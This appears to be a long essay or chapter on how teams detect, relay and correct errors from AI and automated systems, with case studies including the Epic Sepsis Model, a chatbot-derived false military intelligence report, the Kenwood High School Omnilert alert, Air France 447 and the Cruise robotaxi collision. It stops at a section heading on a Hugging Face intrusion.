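American hospitals faced this ambiguity at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan health system's clinical intelligence committee, describes the score in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6. If the score were exact, 94 of every 100 patients who scored 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so staff had to put up with many false alerts even before the pandemic.

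Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in four health systems in the periods three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Two weeks later, daily alerts had reached 1,504.

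The missing surgical patients explain only part of this. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953, a share of 14% among the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose illness triggered alerts for some other reason.

At Michigan, nurses raised the problem. Singh says they reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses noticed the problem from their own workload, and nobody needed to work out the model's error rate before acting. Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts, partly to check whether the number matched the nurses' reports, and it did.

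It is less clear that the model had become less accurate. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Singh and others called the alerts spurious and blamed changes in the patients. They used the case to illustrate dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes the mismatch as a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In 2020, a feverish patient was much more likely than before to have a virus.

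But Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis caused by the coronavirus in 28.2% of infected patients' stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. An alert for such a patient would have been correct but possibly of little use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infection. The case is best described as a flood of alerts that staff could not use, an unknown number of which were wrong. Pausing them was still reasonable, since even accurate alerts do little good if nobody has time to answer them.

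Using Michigan records from 2018 and 2019, researchers found that the same model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already spotted, as Digital Health Insights reports. The pandemic can't explain those misses, because the records predate it. Nurses had no practical way to notice them, since a missed case produces no alert and the patient looks like any other until somebody makes the diagnosis. It took a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays to measure the missed cases, although ward staff had reported the excess alerts within weeks.

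### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can answer almost any question fluently, so its mistakes often give people even less to react to than the nurses had. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School on whether people catch these mistakes. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes some thought. Most could consult a chat assistant, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and, on others, the obvious but wrong one with a confident explanation. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but its age matters little because the researchers had decided when it would be wrong.

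The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with no assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. When people did consult it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

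Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, and consider it broader than automation bias.

The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The assistant's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm, and it is still large. The experiments recorded only participants' answers and confidence, so they don't show whether those who followed the assistant stopped thinking or thought about the puzzle and were persuaded.

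Some accounts of the work go further than the data. Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats the researchers' claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad claim. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiments do not show this, and if anything, participants' higher confidence suggests that they did not know the AI was wrong.

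The second experiment tested time pressure by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants did worse overall. On the one puzzle that everyone attempted without the assistant, 32.6% of them were right, compared with 46.9% of the people who had no time limit. But when they asked for advice and it was wrong, they followed it at about the same rate, 72% compared with 75%. A countdown in an online experiment is mild pressure, though, and may not tell us much about a control room during an emergency.

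In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Feedback seems likely to have helped, because it showed participants that the assistant could be wrong while they still had puzzles to solve. The flood control room gets no such early feedback, since it learns whether the forecast was right only when the river peaks.

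Deciding whether one knows enough to answer is also different from solving a puzzle. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit, and always let people decline to answer. They deliberately used a language model that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

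In the first experiment, people with no AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask for it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the researchers measured confidence, it averaged about 30 out of 100 without advice and 76 with it. Yet people with access to the advice were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference, as they declined only 1% of the questions when it appeared automatically.

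Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, researchers paid people ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. People then asked the AI for advice less often and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. Another group, with the same incentives but no AI, declined 41%.

These experiments show how people behave when a wrong answer is available and they have only their memory to check it against. They don't show how often AI systems are wrong, since the researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors. In an emergency, saying "I don't know" often prompts someone to find out. If the manager admits that he doesn't know whether Mill Lane is dry, he will probably radio the field crew, but he may not think to do so if the map already shows an answer.

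### The cues that gave errors away

People tend to catch the language model errors that are easy to look up. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students described noticing nonexistent references and false claims. The study argues that flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because detecting it takes expert knowledge. This is plausible, but students can only report the errors they eventually found, so their accounts can't show how many they missed.

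*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this more directly by giving people chains of reasoning from a language model, some with deliberate errors, and asking whether they saw a problem. People's trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was faulty. They also tended to accept arguments with missing steps, apparently because they thought the steps too obvious to mention. Disagreement is a useful cue for someone who already has a good idea of the answer, but not much use to a flood manager who is consulting the model because he doesn't know how high the river will rise. Showing him the model's reasoning might not help much either.

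Researchers have often tried to include cues in an AI system's output that it might be wrong. Several of the earlier experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) added wording that expressed uncertainty, or included explanations or sources. Another measured whether people accepted a confident answer or looked the matter up. Looking it up has an advantage in an emergency because it can reveal an error that the system gives no sign of.

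People can also watch for changes in the conditions a system works under. Finlayson and colleagues list changes that should prompt hospital staff to question a model, including new equipment, new treatments, unfamiliar diseases and software updates. In one example, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Each prediction might still have looked reasonable to a doctor, but everyone on the ward would have known that the software had changed, which was reason enough to test the model.

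Their checklist asks frontline staff to report such changes and a hospital committee to monitor the model's accuracy. They offer it as advice and report no trial, so this work doesn't show how many failures it would catch. Its advantage is that staff can use it without knowing how the model works. Similarly, if a storm has brought down trees all along the valley, the forecaster has good reason to send someone to look at the river, even if every number on her screen seems normal.

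## How a wrong output spreads through a team

Many people who act on a forecast never see the screen it came from. They get it second or third hand, from a phone call or a line in a situation report, and each retelling can give them less reason to doubt it.

Suppose the flood model predicts a peak of 3.1 metres and gives a likely range of 2.7 to 3.7. The flood wall tops out at 3.6 metres, so the upper end of that range matters a good deal. The forecast might then travel like this:

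| Who passes it on | What they pass on | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster to manager, in person | "It'll peak at 3.1 and Mill Lane stays dry" | The range, which goes higher than the wall |
| Manager, in the situation report | "River to peak below the wall. Mill Lane dry." | The figure, and the fact that a model produced it |
| Evacuation officer to minibus driver, by phone | "Mill Lane is clear" | Any hint that this is a forecast |

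Everyone in this chain behaves reasonably. The manager is busy, so the forecaster gives him one number instead of three, and the driver has no use for a range of river levels. But the statement that reaches the driver sounds as if someone has gone to look at the road. If he had heard "the model predicts the lane will stay dry", he might have asked whether anyone had checked.

The message has lost its provenance, the record of where information came from and what people or software have done to it. The driver can't recover that record from "Mill Lane is clear", and he may well assume that somebody before him verified the message.

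Language models make it easier for a wrong output to spread, because anyone can use one to turn rough notes into a finished document in seconds. Careful formatting used to be weak evidence that someone had spent time on a document, but now it is hardly evidence at all.

### A chatbot's answer in an official format

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets repeated the story.

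Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. It says the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, drawn from intercepted communications, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst knew the answer came from a chatbot but, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, did not realise it was wrong.

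The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out. Military decision-makers, who are used to relying on reports in that format, now had the claim about the cargo but apparently no sign that it was a chatbot's interpretation of a manifest. The people preparing to board the ship were one step further away and probably knew even less about where the claim came from.

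Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The published accounts don't explain who asked for this closer look, or why. It came shortly before the boarding, so the seriousness of the operation may have prompted it more than anything in the text did. If so, the safeguard was fragile, because it worked only because a boarding takes time to prepare and seizing a Chinese ship is alarming. If the same chatbot error had only moved a patrol boat a few miles, it might never have received a second look.

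The whole account rests on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the move towards an interception, but only two for the detail that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

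It is unclear what the ship was carrying. This matters because a human analyst might have made the same mistake if the cargo was industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses, but the error would be much stranger if it was furniture. It is also unclear whether the analyst told anyone about the chatbot before the report went out.

Even the press coverage lost details as it spread. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the misidentification to a chatbot, but the page's one-line summary attributes it to an analyst and doesn't mention the chatbot. Most outlets described a plan to intercept and board the ship, while Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reported that the military nearly attacked it. According to Ynetnews, one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case, but The Maritime Executive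 attributed the claim to "sources". These changes are small, but each happened in a single retelling by professional writers who could check the original.

The military had no common procedure for catching such errors. Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and Hindustan Times reports that there is no single set of standards for verifying what the tools produce. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even if people keep control of nuclear weapons, AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them.

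### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a packet of crisps. Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from school cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police still came and drew their guns on him.

Under the school system's procedure, trained safety staff look at each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody does anything more. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman:

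- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The school system's safety director, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
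- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described its findings. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the alert. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed its link to a video, and paused the video to zoom in. According to the Inspector General, zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

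So the correction was probably on the principal's phone while they studied the picture that it corrected. In a technical sense it had arrived.

The message also changed on its way to the officers. It began as an alert about a possible gun in a camera image, awaiting review. By the time the first officer arrived, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no indication that only software had detected the weapon. Meanwhile, the police department's facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, but its precinct was sending a car. In terms of distributed situation awareness, the system as a whole had the information it needed, but the facilitator and the precinct never exchanged it.

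School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended, but it was still an AI failure. The review meant to catch such errors worked well, and the case would have ended at 7:06 if the principal had seen the cancellation or reached the safety staff.

The Inspector General found that the movement, position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert, while a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Investigators found no evidence that the system was biased, but the student's grandfather still believes that race played a part and questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. According to WMAR, a local television station, the investigation also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved.

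The student and three friends later sued the school system, the police department, the school board, the principal, a safety officer and the company behind Omnilert, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). They allege that at least six police cars arrived, that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. These claims come from the lawsuit, not from the Inspector General's findings.

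According to the complaint, an officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches turned up no weapons. If so, at least one officer knew or guessed by then that the report had started with the camera system. The remark doesn't show whether he knew this earlier or whether he had heard about the cancellation.

### Why the correction fell behind

The false claim about the ship passed from a chatbot to an official report to an operation, and looked more reliable at each stage. At Kenwood, the safety staff had already rejected the original claim, but the correction did not reach everyone who had received it, so the claim could still mislead people without becoming more convincing.

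People have a more urgent reason to pass on a warning that a student may have a gun than a correction saying there is no gun. At Kenwood, the principal therefore phoned the resource officer about the alert, and the officer phoned the precinct, while the cancellation stayed in the text messages.

The cases also differ in how much time people had. Officials had time to re-examine the report while the boarding was being prepared. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, and nobody was likely to investigate the alert in that time. In fast emergencies, the correction has to reach people before they ask for it.

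Corrections also get lost when no AI has made an error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't exchange information were the two central failures behind a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder presents AI as the intended fix for such gaps. AI might help find a buried note, but only if it can access the system where the analyst wrote it.

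### Counting one output twice

When several people repeat a wrong output, it can do more damage because it starts to look like several pieces of evidence.

Suppose software examines camera images of the flood wall and flags a leak in one section. Before the flag, the manager thinks there is a 1% chance that this section is leaking, which is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The software flags 80% of leaking sections and 8% of sound ones, so a flag is ten times as likely if there is a leak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, tells him to multiply his odds by that ratio:

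(1/99) × 10 = 10/99.

Odds of 10 to 99 mean a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The wall is probably fine, but someone should go and look.

The radio operator and the evacuation officer have both seen the flag on the shared map. Each of them separately tells the manager that the wall is leaking, without mentioning the software. If he takes these as two independent reports, he multiplies by ten twice:

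(1/99) × 10 × 10 = 100/99.

This is a probability of 100/199, or about 50%. He may now move people away from a wall that is more than 90% likely to be sound.

| Times he counts the flag | Odds of a leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Once | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Twice | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Three times | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The 50% would be correct if the second report were independent, for example if it came from different equipment that was equally accurate but made unrelated mistakes. Many second opinions are only partly independent. Suppose the team runs another program on the same images, and half the time it repeats the first one's answer. Otherwise it judges independently, with the same error rates. After the first program flags a section, the second will flag it too with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if it is leaking, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54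 if it is sound. Its agreement multiplies the odds of a leak by only 0.90/0.54, or about 1.7, which raises the manager's estimate from 9% to 14%. That is an increase of 5 percentage points, compared with 41 for a fully independent report.

An official format can make a reader too confident even when only one copy reaches him. Suppose a commander starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a claim is true, and thinks a standard intelligence report should multiply those odds by 1,000 because experienced people normally check such reports. If this report contains an unchecked chatbot answer that should multiply the odds by only ten, he will be 91% sure of something he should consider 9% likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published what the officers in the ship case believed, but the example shows how a change of format could have had the same effect as three witnesses.

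The ship story is easy to count more than once, because a reader who sees it in five outlets has still seen only CNN's reporting. Readers also cannot tell whether the four sources learned of the incident separately or partly from one another.

Repeated claims are also harder to correct. When the manager learns that the software was wrong about the wall, he should go back to 1%. If he applies the correction only to the radio operator's report, he will divide his odds by ten once and end up at 9%, because he is still counting the evacuation officer's report of the same error.

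### Labels, corrections and confirmed receipt

After the Kenwood investigation, the Inspector General recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app rather than text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and hold biannual training for executives and police. The school system agreed. These recommendations are sensible, but they come from an inquiry into one incident and have not been tested in a trial. Investigators also could not confirm that administrators had received training before the system went live, because the school system supplied no attendance records.

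A provenance label would address the ship case most directly, but it has to be specific to be useful. The label "AI-assisted" would cover both of the analyst's uses of AI, although asking a chatbot to identify the cargo was far riskier than asking it to format a report. The Pentagon also wants to give AI tools to about three million people, so nearly every document might soon carry that label, and readers would learn nothing from it. A better label would have said, "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and nobody has checked its answer."

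The label also has to stay with the claim when the document is next summarized. If it is an ordinary sentence in the text, the next person or program to shorten the document may well cut it. A separate field that software copies along with the claim is harder to lose, though it won't carry over when someone relays the claim by phone. Giving each original output a reference number would also help with double counting. If the radio operator and the evacuation officer both quote flag 27, the manager can see that they are repeating the same report of a leak.

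Labelling text as AI output helps only if readers take the label into account. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people usually followed a chatbot's wrong advice even though they knew it came from a chatbot, so a commander might read the label and still rely on the output. The label would at least give a sceptical colleague a reason to speak up and show her which part of the report to check.

For Kenwood, the most useful change would be to attach the correction to the original message. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, which is easy to miss while looking at a picture. If the alert's video page had displayed a large "CANCELLED 7:06" across the image, the principal would probably have seen it while enlarging the student's hand. The app might do something like this, although the Inspector General's stated reason for preferring the app was the common format.

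The school system could also wait for the review before it alerts people who have no part in it. At Kenwood, this would have delayed the message to the principal by about two minutes, and by then there would have been no reason to send it. But if the gun is real, two minutes is a long time for people in the building to go without a warning. Sending alerts to fewer people involves a similar tradeoff, because it leaves fewer people to spread a false alarm but also fewer to notice a mistaken cancellation.

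An automatic correction cannot reach people who heard the original message in conversation. Once the principal had spoken to the resource officer, someone had to tell the precinct about the cancellation in person or by phone. A dispatcher could send the car at once and call the safety office while it is on its way. This would not delay the response to a real threat, and at Kenwood it would have left up to six minutes to radio the officers that staff had cancelled the alert.

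A named person should confirm receipt of a cancellation. The safety office would treat the cancellation as complete only when the principal had replied, and would phone if no reply came within a minute or so. At Kenwood, the office would have had time for several calls before 7:17. The reply should repeat the content, such as "alert cancelled, no police", because a tap on an "OK" button shows only that somebody touched the screen.

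Confirmation has to stay rare enough for people to take it seriously. Omnilert has sent the county's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Suppose there were 5,000 over two years, or about seven a day. One reply to each alert is manageable across a whole school system. If all fifteen recipients had to confirm every alert, they would send about a hundred replies a day, and many would soon be confirming messages they had not read.

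## Working out what is happening after a surprise

A team that knows an output is wrong may still not know what is going on. The flood manager can accept that Mill Lane is under water without knowing why, and until he finds out, he can't tell whether the bridge will flood next.

Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its user did not expect. Much of the early research was on airliner cockpits. Earl Wiener, who studied pilots in the 1980s, reported that they kept asking what their automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. These questions match Endsley's three levels of awareness quite closely. People can often answer the first question by looking at a screen, but answering the second takes sensemaking.

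### Keeping, amending or replacing a frame

Gary Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso set out data-frame theory at length in 2007. According to *Data-Frame Theory* on Gary Klein's website, sensemaking means fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. People do both at once, because the frame determines what they notice and what they notice determines whether they keep the frame. In the flood room, the process would go like this:

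1. Early cues, here steady rain and a low gauge, suggest the frame "slow rise".
2. The frame keeps the forecaster's attention on the bridge gauge and off the footbridge upstream.
3. The field crew's report doesn't fit, so either the report or the frame must be wrong.
4. She defends, amends or replaces the frame. She can decide that the crew are in the wrong street. She can keep "slow rise" but add a blocked drain in the lane. Or she can switch to "the river is blocked" and go back over data she had ignored.
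5. The frame she ends up with gives her new expectations to check. If trees are blocking the river, the water should be much higher above the footbridge than below it.

Defending a frame is often right. Control rooms get plenty of odd readings, many of them from faulty sensors and misheard calls. The trouble starts when people explain away each oddity separately and then forget it. Suppose the forecaster is 95% sure of her frame, which is odds of 19 to 1. She then gets three independent reports, each of them three times as likely if the frame is wrong. After one report her odds should fall to 19 to 3, or about 86%. After all three they should be 19 to 27, or about 41%, and she should be looking for another frame. If she goes back to 95% each time she dismisses a report, she will never get there, however reasonable each dismissal seemed. (Klein and colleagues don't express the theory in probabilities,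 but the arithmetic shows why it matters that people remember their doubts.)

Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* points out that experts and novices construct, question, elaborate and replace frames in the same ways. Klein and colleagues attribute the experts' advantage mainly to their richer frames. A forecaster with ten winters of experience knows a dozen reasons why a river might behave strangely but may know only one or two why a forecasting model might, and she can't easily switch to a frame she doesn't have.

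The theory describes doubt better than it predicts it. It doesn't specify how large a mismatch has to be before a person questions the frame, so after an accident an investigator can always say that somebody defended a frame for too long. It is still useful for organising what people saw and did, as long as investigators infer the frame from people's words and actions rather than from the outcome.

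### How a group loses its sense of events

Most of the procedure above could happen in one person's head. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, was more interested in groups. *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) describes sensemaking in this tradition as a social process. People work out what is happening by coordinating with others, acting, and seeing what happens as a result. They also work out who they are in the situation and what their role requires.

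Weick's best-known case is the Mann Gulch fire, which he analysed in 1993. In August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) landed near a fire in Montana, where a local fire guard joined them. They expected a "10 o'clock fire", one they could have under control by ten the next morning, but thirteen of the sixteen died.

The men stopped to eat and one took photographs. Weick argued that this reinforced their belief by making the fire seem less serious, since people would not normally have supper in the path of a dangerous one. Their roles then became unclear. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had left his deputy in charge while he scouted ahead. He came back, turned the crew around, and soon told them to drop their tools, which left them unsure whether they were still a crew fighting a fire. They talked too little to hold the group together, because many hardly knew each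 other and the fire was very loud.

Dodge then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and called the men into the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Nobody joined him. He survived by lying down in the ashes, and two others by reaching the ridge. Weick concluded that the crew's organisation and its shared understanding of events had collapsed together, each collapse worsening the other.

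Weick's analysis covers one fire and relies largely on a book by Norman Maclean for the details. It can't show that more talk would have saved anyone from a fire that moved faster than most of them could run. But the escape fire is a useful example for teams that work with AI systems, because Dodge's right answer looked mad to people who had no frame in which lighting a fire made sense. If the flood software opened a sluice gate and sent water towards the town, the manager might well close it again, whether the software had made a mistake or had found the only way to save the wall.

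### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorders. This timeline comes from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

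| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What the crew saw, heard or said |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. One display's speed falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 02:10:16 | Begins to climb | The pilot not flying says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:51 | Approaches a stall | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
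| 02:11:42 | Falls at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns. The warning stops within seconds |
| About 02:12:17 | Nose drops after the flying pilot pushes forward | Speeds reappear and the warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

The cockpit displays showed the effects of the fault but not its cause. The flight computers had rejected the speed readings because they were inconsistent, but no message on the central display indicated this. The pilot not flying read out that automatic thrust was gone and that the controls had switched to a mode with fewer protections. More messages replaced these before he could work out what connected them.

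Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier. In that exercise the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. The real event looked so different that neither called for the procedure. The BEA thinks they may have mistaken the messages they saw for additional faults and concluded that the problem was much more complicated than lost airspeed.

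An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle. The A330's stall warning sounds when the measured angle is too high, but the computers treat the angle readings as unreliable and discard them when the measured speed falls below 60 knots. The warning could therefore be silent because the aircraft had recovered, or because it was so deeply stalled that the computers had discarded the readings.

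This meant the warning would have misled anyone using it to judge which action was working. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose past 60 knots and the warning came back. When he raised the nose, the warning stopped. According to the BEA, he appears to have responded to the returning warning at least twice by pulling the nose up.

The stopping and starting of the stall warning probably did not cause the accident, because recovery was already very unlikely by the time it began. It did more to confuse the captain, who walked in just as the warning stopped. The earlier 54 seconds mattered more. The warning sounded continuously, the aircraft was probably shaking, and neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds, so they may not have taken in the stall warning. They may also have dismissed it because of the two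 brief warnings at the start. Crews in earlier incidents had done the same, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failing unique to these two pilots.

The flying pilot may have had a different frame, that the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA offers this as a possibility, because he never stated a diagnosis aloud. But he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust, and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The noisy air and an arrow on his display indicating acceleration fitted this frame, and his training had associated shaking with overspeed as well as stalling. The guidance bars on his display also vanished and came back, at times indicating that he should raise the nose, and their return would have made them look trustworthy.

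Whether the two men shared a frame depends on how broadly "frame" is defined. The BEA considers that they shared a picture of the situation once both had noticed that the speeds were wrong, but that this was not enough for a joint plan. Elsewhere it allows that "we've lost the speeds" might have referred to the limit markings on the speed scale rather than to the airspeed itself. Even if both knew the airspeed readings were wrong, they shared only that fact, and neither said what it implied or what he meant to do about it. The pilot not flying asked his colleague to descend without giving a height or an angle to aim for, then went back to looking for the fault. He also switched the source of his colleague's speed reading without discussing it, which accidentally kept it wrong for longer.

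Roles had also blurred, much as Weick described. The captain had left the less experienced co-pilot in charge without explicitly saying so. The other co-pilot, who had more than twice the flying hours and a management post, took the lead although no one had assigned it to him. At one point he took over the controls, and the less experienced co-pilot immediately took them back without saying anything. When the captain returned, they told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to know the order in which things had happened, but there was no time to ask.

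The aircraft had conventional automation, not AI, and it followed fixed rules, so the BEA could later explain every start and stop of the warning. Some of the same problems can occur with an AI system, which can also report an effect without its cause, go silent for more than one reason, or resume its advice in a way that makes the advice look sound. A colleague who arrives halfway through still has to work out what happened earlier. However, a team facing strange behaviour from an AI agent may have no written procedure for it, whereas the Air France crew had one that fitted the fault, although they didn't recognise the fault.

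### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi hit her too. Cruise later explained that the taxi had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She suffered serious injuries.

Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a bump on the side of the car, but it is about the worst thing the car could do with a person underneath. A human driver who had just seen someone land in front of the car would probably have stopped and got out to look, knowing the person might still be there.

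Poor communication then hampered the company's own sensemaking. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators the next day, and that those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials. That account comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). Cruise paid for the investigation, although the findings criticize the company.

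In other meetings, the Cruise staff did know that the car had dragged the woman. CarExpert reports that they played a video to explain the accident, but technical problems stopped it from playing properly. Electrek (2024) describes a 45-second recording that Cruise said it had tried to send in full, of which only part arrived because of "internet connectivity issues". The staff were relying on the video to show the dragging, which was the most important fact about the accident. When it failed, someone needed to say in a sentence what had happened.

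Cruise's leaders had a frame that made the sentence easy to leave out. Axios reports that they concentrated on making sure the press knew another driver had caused the original collision. This was true, and the dragging didn't contradict it, so nothing forced them to question it. Data-frame theory is mostly about frames that turn out to be false, but a true frame can be just as damaging if it draws attention away from what matters. In this case, regulators needed to know whether the car was safe after an impact.

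The differences in understanding persisted, and Cruise officials did not correct the public account even after they had seen the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless licence on 24 October, three weeks after the accident, according to a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report by the software engineer Dan Luu. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm found "a fundamental misapprehension" in Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Axios describes a misunderstanding of what regulators required and expected. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reports that executives had treated regulators as adversaries. The bad internet connection does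 not fully explain the gap, because even if a better one had delivered the video, staff in those conditions would still have had reasons not to draw attention to the end of it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

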